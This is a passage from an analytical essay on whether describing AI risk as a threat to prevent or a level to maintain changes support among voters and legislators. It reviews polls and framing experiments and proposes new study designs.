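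However, agreeing with the two statements means supporting different things. An off switch is a specific safeguard, while Congress could "address" a risk with anything from a hearing to a ban. Someone might doubt that the risk is serious and still want an off switch as a precaution. Someone else might be terrified of losing control but think a clever enough AI would get round any switch. If these two groups are about the same size, the percentages will match even though the statements appeal to different people.

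The same people also judged all three statements. Tables from the AI Policy Institute (2026) show that 1,005 or 1,006 people answered each one, and they did so without the week-long break that Levin and colleagues used in their framing study. A voter who has just agreed that humans could lose control of AI would feel rather inconsistent rejecting an off switch. Showing each person only one statement would avoid this, but confirming a true two-point gap would then take about 5,000 people per statement.

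None of the statements came with an opposing argument, and some people agree with almost any statement in a poll, so all three figures are probably somewhat high. The institute also has a stake in the result. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, a press release about an earlier survey, includes the message that voters "want lawmakers to act", although the institute calls its research independent.

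Pollsters without that stake have found similar majorities. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies. So the institute is probably right that most voters want control over AI, though its poll can't show which description of control they prefer.

### Eight questions about oversight

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight "framings". In five, respondents chose between two approaches, and in the other three, they supported or opposed a single proposal.

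| Oversight option | Alternative | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory safety measures | no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Law requiring companies to run safety tests before release | oppose | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review | focus on developing AI quickly | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review before release | light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required government review | voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
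| Formal safety review process | oppose | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards | company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Safety testing by government experts | oppose | 59% | 23% |

The eight questions cover different policies, which makes them hard to compare. In one of the two questions on testing, government experts test the models, and critics warn that this could give the government too much influence over private companies. In the other, the law requires companies to run the tests themselves. A voter who distrusts the government could easily oppose the first policy and support the second, which might explain much of the 12-point gap.

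The institute says the range of 59% to 78% came from split-sample experiments, in which different respondents see different versions of a question. The published results don't seem to fit that description, because they include a note about the smaller sample wherever only some people answered a question, and none of the eight questions has such a note.

Given this range, a campaigner who wants to report that "voters support AI oversight" can choose a figure from under three-fifths to nearly four-fifths without misquoting the poll.

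### A ban with two different rivals

The poll also asked about banning new data centres in the respondent's community. Fifty-seven percent chose the ban over a data centre with no rules specific to AI, but 38% chose it over a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety requirements. The AI Policy Institute gave this result the heading "The same ban, two framings" on its website.

However, the two questions described the ban in the same way and changed only the alternative. A voter whose first choice is a data centre with rules, and whose last choice is one without rules, would choose the ban in the first question and the data centre in the second without changing their preferences. The version with rules also promised help for workers, such as retraining, so some people may have switched because of jobs.

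The same thing happened on a larger scale with a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's. Described in almost the same words each time, the ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17% but lost to compulsory safety measures by 66% to 21%. The ban is in effect a level description, because it would keep AI's power at or below where it is now.

So if a study gave different options to readers of a threat description and readers of a level description, the options alone could produce an enormous difference between the two groups.

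### Tests that did vary the wording

In April 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause on some AI development, the polling company YouGov split its respondents into three groups. The first group said whether they supported a pause. The second answered after reading about the support for it, and the third after reading about both support and opposition. Support for a pause was 58%, 61% and 60%, respectively.

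Everyone judged the same pause, so this is a much better test than comparing the institute's questions. But it varied the arguments people read rather than the description of the risk. It also does not rule out small effects, because reliably detecting a difference between 58% and 61% would take about 4,200 people per group.

A week later, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found 51% support among 2,444 Americans. Its question said that only "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. This more neutral wording may explain the lower figure, as the organisation suggests, but Rethink Priorities also recruited people from a different website, and 20% of its respondents said they were neutral, so the gap of seven to ten points can't all be attributed to wording.

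In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe (2019, *Artificial Intelligence*) asked 2,000 Americans whether a technology requires careful management, varying its name between "AI", "robots" and "AI and robots". Overall, 82% agreed, and the name made no clear difference.

Another part of that survey comes closer to comparing threats with levels, although Zhang and Dafoe didn't design it for that purpose. Each person rated the importance of five challenges drawn at random from a list of 13. Five of the 13 headings began with "prevent", such as preventing AI cyber attacks. Four others were about protecting, guaranteeing or making sure of something good, such as protecting data privacy or making sure AI systems are safe.

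On a scale from 0 to 3, the ratings in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* average 2.53 for the five "prevent" challenges and 2.56 for the other four. The small gap is only weak evidence that the wording makes no difference, because the topics differ and nearly everything on the list scored about 2.5. In both groups, the explanations under the headings also described dangers, so a respondent who read about "protecting" privacy then read what might go wrong.

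### Five surveys that agree on the direction

Wording could still matter more for general attitudes to AI than for support for a particular policy. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys that asked about AI in different ways. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but the margin varied widely. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. In a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm.

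One reason for the difference is that Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose. A level description in which AI could raise or lower trust also gives readers a respectable way not to take a side.

Roser included only surveys that recruited people at random. He left out panels that anyone can join, citing one such poll in which 20% of young Americans agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed. The AI Policy Institute's poll would not have qualified because it used panels that anyone can join. Its respondents, though, were also far more often concerned about AI (56%) than excited (18%).

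In September 2026, 73% of respondents told Quinnipiac that they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that they believe there is such a risk, which perhaps reads too much into the result. The question asked how concerned people were that AI "could potentially" do this, and someone might say "somewhat concerned" about almost any possibility that bad.

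### A lead as a level to keep

Politicians also talk about keeping America's lead over China, which is another level, besides human control, that AI policy might try to maintain. The research organisation RAND has polled Americans about that lead in both ways. Its *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports the answers of 2,000 people on scales from 0 to 10.

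| Question | Answered 10 | Answered 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| How important is it that the United States is the world leader in AI? | 37% | 72% |
| How concerned would you be if China became the world leader? | 38% | 72% |

The first question is about a position to hold and the second is about a bad event, and the answers are almost identical. This comparison isn't an experiment either. The questions differ in more than framing, because "important" and "concerned" measure different things and the two countries could also end up level.

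Although the totals matched, people who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important than others did, but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND suggests that answers to the first question reflect hopes for the technology, while answers to the second reflect feelings about China. Two descriptions can therefore produce the same percentage for different reasons, which averages alone would not show.

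A more basic problem with promising to keep the lead is that few Americans think the United States has one. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 12% of 3,488 adults thought the United States was more advanced in AI than China. Thirty-six percent thought China was ahead, 18% thought the two were about equal, and most of the rest were unsure.

Most people, then, do not think "maintain America's lead" describes the present. Those who think China is ahead will take the phrase as either a mistake or a promise to overtake China, and status quo bias would not lead them to favour a lead they don't believe exists. Others may learn from the phrase that America leads, and change their answers for that reason. The trust example avoids this problem by stating the current figure of 60%, but there is no agreed figure for who is ahead in AI.

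### Does keeping the lead mean fewer rules?

People on both sides of the argument about regulation bring up the lead. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him as an example of how officials and AI companies use talk of a race to limit regulation at home and weaken agreements abroad.

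But keeping a lead can also justify restrictions. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 71% preferred keeping AI away from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage" to giving developers the freedom to innovate, while 17% preferred the freedom to innovate. The first option combines a threat with a level, so we can't tell which of them attracted people. In the same poll, 64% supported limits on sharing AI technology with rival countries, and 70% supported requiring protection against foreign theft of the technology.

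Another question linked keeping a lead to having fewer rules. In its wording, some leaders wanted to help American companies innovate quickly and "stay ahead of foreign competitors", while some officials worried about serious security risks. Among voters, 19% preferred to focus on developing AI quickly and 69% on safety review. Most of these voters seem to want an American advantage but don't accept that it requires leaving companies alone.

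*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and potentially fall behind, to reduce that risk. Many, especially Trump voters, also prioritised staying ahead of other countries.

This result suggests that a level to maintain, such as a lead, can count against restraint when people think the two conflict, even if the threat is frightening. It doesn't show that mentioning the lead reduced support for slowing down, because apparently no comparison group answered the same question without that mention.

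In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). A year earlier, a majority in another Change Research survey had supported maintaining America's lead.

The Politico and Change Research results may differ because the questions asked people to give up different things. A country can require safety tests and still hope to stay ahead, whereas slowing down sounds like giving up some of that lead immediately. The two polls also surveyed different people. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a third poll in which safety rules were more popular than staying ahead of China, but a coalition of creative organisations that campaigns on AI commissioned that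 poll.

### Messages about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey also included a randomised experiment on talk of a race, and no newer one of the kind seems to exist. All 2,000 participants read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The other three each read a further message:

- the nationalist message argued that America should invest much more to stay ahead of China;
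- the war message warned that a race could lead to catastrophic accidents, and quoted Elon Musk on a third world war;
- the common humanity message gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who also said that AI could be created "for the good of the world".

Everyone then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* gives the answers for each group.

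| Message | Agree with investing more | Agree with cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 46% |
| War | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% |

The nationalist message comes closest here to describing a level to maintain, and it did not raise support for military investment. One likely reason is that the question asked everyone whether America should invest more "to make sure it doesn't fall behind China's", so even people who had read no message saw the argument about the lead just before they answered.

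Only the war message had a statistically significant effect. Zhang and Dafoe report that it lowered agreement with military investment "by 27%", although the share who agreed fell only from 49% to 46%. The 27% probably refers to the average answer, which fell from about 0.62 to 0.43 on a scale from −2 to 2. That difference is about d = 0.16, similar in size to the other effects of messages about AI. By a rough calculation, the effect (p ≈ 0.02) would not remain significant after a strict correction for the six comparisons.

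The common humanity message contained the same paragraph about the danger as the war message but did not have the same effect. Perhaps the hopeful ending of the Hawking quotation softened the warning, or the Musk quotation about a world war made military AI in particular look like a bad idea. Either way, the quotation seems to have mattered as much as the description of the threat.

People's answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so those who wanted to invest more in military AI were about as likely as others to want to cooperate with China. This resembles the Change Research surveys, in which voters wanted both safety and a lead until they had to choose between them.

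### Control and the lead compared

The clearest comparison between two levels comes from AP-NORC, which asked 2,140 American adults in September 2026 how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important to ensure that AI stays under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

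So support differed by more than 30 points between two things a government might try to maintain. In RAND's survey, by contrast, results were almost the same whether the question was about America keeping the lead or China taking it. Together, these comparisons suggest that which level a writer chooses matters more than whether the writer describes a level or a threat, though neither comparison is an experiment.

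The choice of level may also affect whether a policy divides the parties. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to human control, but the parties differed more on competing with other countries. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it extremely or very important for America to lead the world in AI.

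A bill might delay the release of every powerful AI model by six months for safety tests. A senator could defend it with "keep AI under human control", and an opponent could attack it with "keep America's lead in AI". Both phrases are level descriptions. A researcher who tested only the first and found that it raised support for the bill would be wrong to conclude that level descriptions generally raise support for regulation.

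A better test would vary the level and the wording separately, with each participant reading one of four sentences about the same bill:

| | Level wording | Threat wording |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Keep AI under human control." | "Prevent AI from escaping human control." |
| National lead | "Keep America's lead in AI." | "Prevent America from losing its lead in AI." |

Detecting a small effect (d = 0.1) would again take more than 3,000 people. Testing whether "keep" and "prevent" work differently for control than for the lead would take several times as many. The researchers should also ask participants beforehand which country they think is ahead.

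## Legislators and local officials

Legislators and officials make the decisions about AI policy, and the same wording might affect them differently than it affects the public. They usually know more about policy than voters do, many have advisers, and they hear from a bill's opponents as well as its supporters, so the choice between "keep" and "prevent" should matter less to them. But politicians work under time pressure, and people who run for office may be unusually comfortable with risk. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) points out that political scientists have held both views of politicians without much direct evidence of how they reason.

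### Six emails about AI

The largest test on AI policy took place in late 2021. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes how two political scientists worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Chance decided which of six emails each one received. The emails contained one of three kinds of content:

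- a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a face-recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China;
- expert information about AI, with a fact sheet;
- basic background on the think tank and a link to its website, which served as the control.

Each kind of content came in two versions, one emphasising technological competition and the other AI's ethical implications. All the emails also invited legislators to a webinar in December 2021. The researchers counted link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance.

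*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the journal article on the experiment, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34% compared with the control. Schiff and Schiff report that the ethical and competition versions were equally engaging in both parties.

The percentages are relative increases, so the number of extra clicks may have been smaller than they suggest. As an invented example, if 100 in every 1,000 control offices had clicked, 128 would have clicked for expert information and 134 for stories. Detecting a gap of six in 1,000 would take about 50,000 offices in each group, several times the number of state legislators in the country. The experiment therefore shows that stories and expertise both attract attention, but it can't show that they do so equally well.

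The comparison between ethics and competition is more precise because about 3,650 offices received each version. It could reliably detect an effect of about d = 0.07, much smaller than the effects most messages about AI have on the public. A large advantage for either theme is therefore unlikely.

This is the closest any experiment on legislators comes to comparing a level to maintain with a threat. The competition theme suggests a position for the country to hold, and the story of the wrongful arrest describes a harm to prevent. But the comparison is imprecise, because a message about Chinese progress can be as threatening as one about a false arrest. The two messages also give legislators different facts, so this is another case of emphasis framing. The experiment did not test two wordings of the same goal, such as "keep America's lead" and "prevent America from losing its lead".

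### From a click to a vote

The experiment measured attention, which a bill needs at the start, but not support for a bill or decisions to spend money. Opening a link takes a few seconds, and an aide may have done it. A legislator can also read a fact sheet to argue against it.

Clicks do have one advantage over survey answers. *Which information do politicians pay attention to* tracked whether political candidates followed links about climate change and public schools, and it notes that they had no interviewer to impress. A legislator may tell a researcher that AI is a priority just to be polite, but one who opens a fact sheet on AI at work probably has some interest in the subject.

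Experiments on other subjects suggest that stories can raise lawmakers' attention but lower their support. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five trials on addiction and recovery, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. Stories seemed to attract more attention, although these lawmakers had already championed the subject. But Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories can weaken state legislators' support for early childcare policies. A campaigner who chose a story about AI because it won the most clicks could therefore end up with fewer votes.

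Effects can also differ by party in ways that an average doesn't show. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) reports an experiment with 6,509 state legislators in which adding local economic data to emails about childhood adversity made only Democrats more likely to open them. The similar results for both parties in Schiff and Schiff's experiment are reassuring, but AI was a less partisan issue then.

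An experiment by the political scientist Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring a policy decision. According to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, state legislators he briefed on pending bills became more likely to cosponsor those bills, which means publicly adding their names as supporters. Colleagues who shared an office with the briefed legislators changed their behaviour too. This supports the idea that policymakers respond to information, but Zelizer varied whether legislators got a briefing, which contains far more information than a switch from "prevent" to "keep".

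### Politicians and citizens face the same problems

In 2014 and 2015, Sheffer and colleagues gave elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel a set of decision problems during interviews, and gave the same problems to citizens of those countries in online surveys. One was the disease problem, in which people choose between a programme with a certain outcome and a risky one, with the outcomes described as either lives saved or deaths. The figures come from *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

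| Decision | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the risky disease programme when the text described lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Chose the risky disease programme when the text described deaths | 80% | 71% |
| Chose the economic plan presented as the status quo | 67% | 64% |
| Voted to put another $100 million into a loan programme | 84% | 71% |

The deaths wording raised the share choosing the risky programme by 39 percentage points among 154 politicians and by 35 points among 1,557 citizens. These effects, about d = 0.95 and d = 0.80, are very large, though smaller than the d = 1.2 among Tversky and Kahneman's students.

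The difference between politicians and citizens could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5 by a rough calculation). With so few politicians, the true effect on them could plausibly be anything from two-thirds of the effect on citizens to 1.7 times as large. This range rules out the idea that holding office halves the framing effect, but it doesn't show that politicians are more susceptible than citizens. Most of the politicians were men, and they were older than the average citizen. The overall results were much the same when the researchers compared them with citizens of similar age and sex.

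Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are "as or more subject" to such biases as other people. For the disease problem, the evidence better supports "as subject" than "more subject".

As with students, the result measures only how willing politicians are to gamble, not whether they want a government to act. The smaller effects that Sahn and colleagues found on the public's priorities are a better guide than the 39-point swing to how urgent a minister would find a problem.

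The politicians also presumably answered without asking for advice. In a ministry, an adviser might notice that saving 200 people out of 600 means 400 deaths, and put both numbers in the briefing. The interviews can show how a politician reacts to a sentence, but government decisions usually involve several people and several drafts.

### Is the status quo stronger in parliament?

In another problem, 377 politicians and 4,375 citizens chose between two economic plans. One had 3% growth and a 3% budget deficit, and the other had 5% growth and a 5% deficit. The researchers presented one plan, chosen at random, as the status quo.

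If labeling a plan the status quo made no difference, an average of 50% would choose the plan with that label. For example, if 70% of people preferred the plan with lower growth, 70% would choose the status quo when it was that plan and 30% would choose it when it was the other, which averages 50%. The actual figures of 67% and 64% point to a considerable status quo bias in both groups.

Sheffer and colleagues say that politicians stick to the status quo more than citizens do, but the evidence for that is weak. The three-point gap between the two groups could well be due to chance (p ≈ 0.24), and it depends heavily on Canada, where 76% of politicians and 60% of citizens chose the status quo. Only 74 Canadian politicians took part in this task. In Belgium, which supplied two-thirds of the politicians, the figures were 64% and 65%.

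For AI policy, the more useful finding is that politicians share the bias at all. Like voters, they may support keeping trust in elections at 60% but reject a new law meant to do so. A level description that emphasises keeping things as they are won't solve this problem and might even remind legislators how much they like the present rules.

### Choices about public money

In the hypothetical budget decision about the loan programme, politicians and citizens read that the government had lent $500 million to small businesses and had recovered either $450 million or $300 million. The department in charge wanted another $100 million and forecast that it would recover both this money and the earlier shortfall within a year.

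Politicians were 13 percentage points more likely than citizens to vote for the money, a gap far too large to be chance. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency to keep investing because of earlier losses. But every version of the problem included an earlier loss, so the results don't show how many would have voted yes without one. Politicians were also slightly less likely to vote yes after a loss of $200 million (81%) than after a loss of $50 million (86%), although that difference could be due to chance.

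The 13 points have simpler explanations. Politicians may be more used to approving spending of this size, or may trust a department's forecast more. Anyone who believed the forecast had little reason to refuse, because the government would get all its money back.

In a fourth problem, participants could build a community centre within six months for $10 million or wait two years for a larger budget. On average, politicians wanted $14.3 million to wait and citizens wanted $14.6 million, so politicians were not clearly less patient. Mentioning an election raised the politicians' figure by about $0.6 million, which could be chance (p ≈ 0.15). Funding AI safety research can pose a similar choice, because a government pays now and may see the benefits only after the next election.

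The answers about the community centre also give some support to the view that politicians reason more carefully. Of the 300 politicians, 211 (70%) gave a consistent series of answers, compared with half of the 3,083 citizens. The averages above exclude the inconsistent answers. The difference in consistency may also arise because people pay more attention in an interview than in an online survey. Despite being more consistent in this task, politicians showed the framing effect in the disease problem.

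These two problems come closest to showing how politicians make budget choices, but neither was about AI. The researchers did not vary whether the text described a gain or a loss, and participants did not have to take the money from another programme. Brodeur et al. and Bingaman et al. asked the public about money for AI, but no experiment on policymakers has tested whether describing an AI risk differently changes how much they would spend on it.

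### Staff, specialists and party lines

The results from the disease problem suggest that a change of wording can affect politicians' choices. They don't show whether it would also affect a well-staffed office or a specialist in the subject.

In Schiff and Schiff's experiment, legislatures with more resources, such as full-time staff, engaged more with the emails, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws. Both findings are about who has the time or need to read about AI. A well-staffed office could open more emails and still be harder to persuade with a clever opening sentence, and a legislator from a state without AI laws might have more to learn.

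Helfer and Van Aelst (2020) gave Dutch and Swiss politicians fictional news reports and studied which ones would lead them to take political action. Negative reports had a greater effect, which suggests that politicians could respond more to a threat description than to a neutral one, although a negative report can also contain bad news that a positive one leaves out. In the Netherlands, politicians reacted to reports on the issues they specialised in, so knowing a subject did not make them ignore news about it, perhaps because colleagues and journalists expect an expert on an issue to respond.

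How a problem is described may also affect which part of government deals with it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Between 2019 and 2022, the parties often cooperated on AI, partly because legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts and neither party was yet closely associated with the issue. Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to subjects the parties already disagreed on.

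Jacobson and colleagues use "subsystem shopping" for attempts to place a new issue in whichever policy area offers the best chance of success. A level description can also place AI in a policy area without anyone intending it. "Keep employment at 75% or above" makes AI look like a matter of labour policy, where the parties have long disagreed about how far government should intervene. "Keep every data centre able to shut down its AI systems within ten minutes" makes it look like a technical safety standard, which engineers could help to draft. A bill might do better under the second description even if nobody's view of AI had changed. Two threat descriptions, one about lost jobs and one about systems that operators cannot stop, could differ in the same way.

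### Who sets legislators' priorities?

Wording could also influence legislators indirectly, through the people they listen to. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) describes New York University research finding that state legislators responded to both national politicians and their constituents, and that politically engaged partisans in their states had more influence than other residents. If that holds for AI, wording that shifts the average poll respondent by three points may matter less than wording that prompts a few hundred party activists to write letters.

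Public discussion seems to affect how much attention federal policymakers give AI more than which of its problems they focus on. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) found that the public led federal policymakers' attention to AI in general but had no special role in drawing them to its ethical side. Schiff's earlier dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), found that ethics got considerable attention in AI policy discussion but was often treated as secondary to innovation and competition with other countries.

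That seems to conflict with the field experiment, in which ethics and competition attracted equal engagement. Both findings could be right, because an office can be as curious about a wrongful arrest as about China while a government still organises its strategy around China. Strategy also depends on budgets, lobbying and existing agencies. Campaigners should therefore be careful about using clicks to predict priorities.

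Local officials might be easier to influence, since few small towns employ anyone to advise on AI. Elected officials in American counties, cities and townships answered two surveys about AI, 524 in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so any change in officials' views could be due to the technology, the news about it or the words people began using for it.

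The research also included an experiment that prompted some local officials to think about AI's long-term effects. Even if everyone in both surveys took part and half of them saw the prompt, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.17 or larger. Prompting officials to look further ahead also differs from describing a risk as a threat or as a level to maintain, because either description can be about next year or the next century.

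### Testing the two descriptions on policymakers

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested how legislators, civil servants or grant-makers respond to different descriptions of AI risk. One obstacle is that these groups are small. Jacobson and colleagues invited 7,355 state legislators to take their survey, and about 2% did. If researchers split 129 legislators into two groups, they could reliably detect only an effect of about d = 0.5, roughly three times as large as most effects that AI messages have on the public.

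An email experiment avoids this problem because the analysis includes every recipient, even those who ignore the message. Researchers could send all state legislators the same forecast about fake videos and the same proposed law, with the goal worded as "prevent trust from falling below 60%" for half of them and "keep trust at 60% or above" for the rest. They could then check public records to see who cosponsored such a bill. If about 5% did, the experiment could detect a difference of roughly 1.4 percentage points between the two groups.

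In practice the experiment would be less precise than that. Only some states would have a suitable bill, and everyone in an office should receive the same version, because Zelizer's results suggest that legislators who share an office would influence one another. The researchers would also need to follow the legislators' ethics rules and tell them who was writing.

Budget decisions need a different kind of test, which a foundation that funds work on AI could run on its own reviewers. Each reviewer would read 20 short applications and divide a fixed sum between them. Half of the applications would state their goal as a threat to prevent and half as a level to maintain, and the foundation would randomly assign which version of each application a reviewer saw. Even 50 reviewers would make 1,000 funding decisions.
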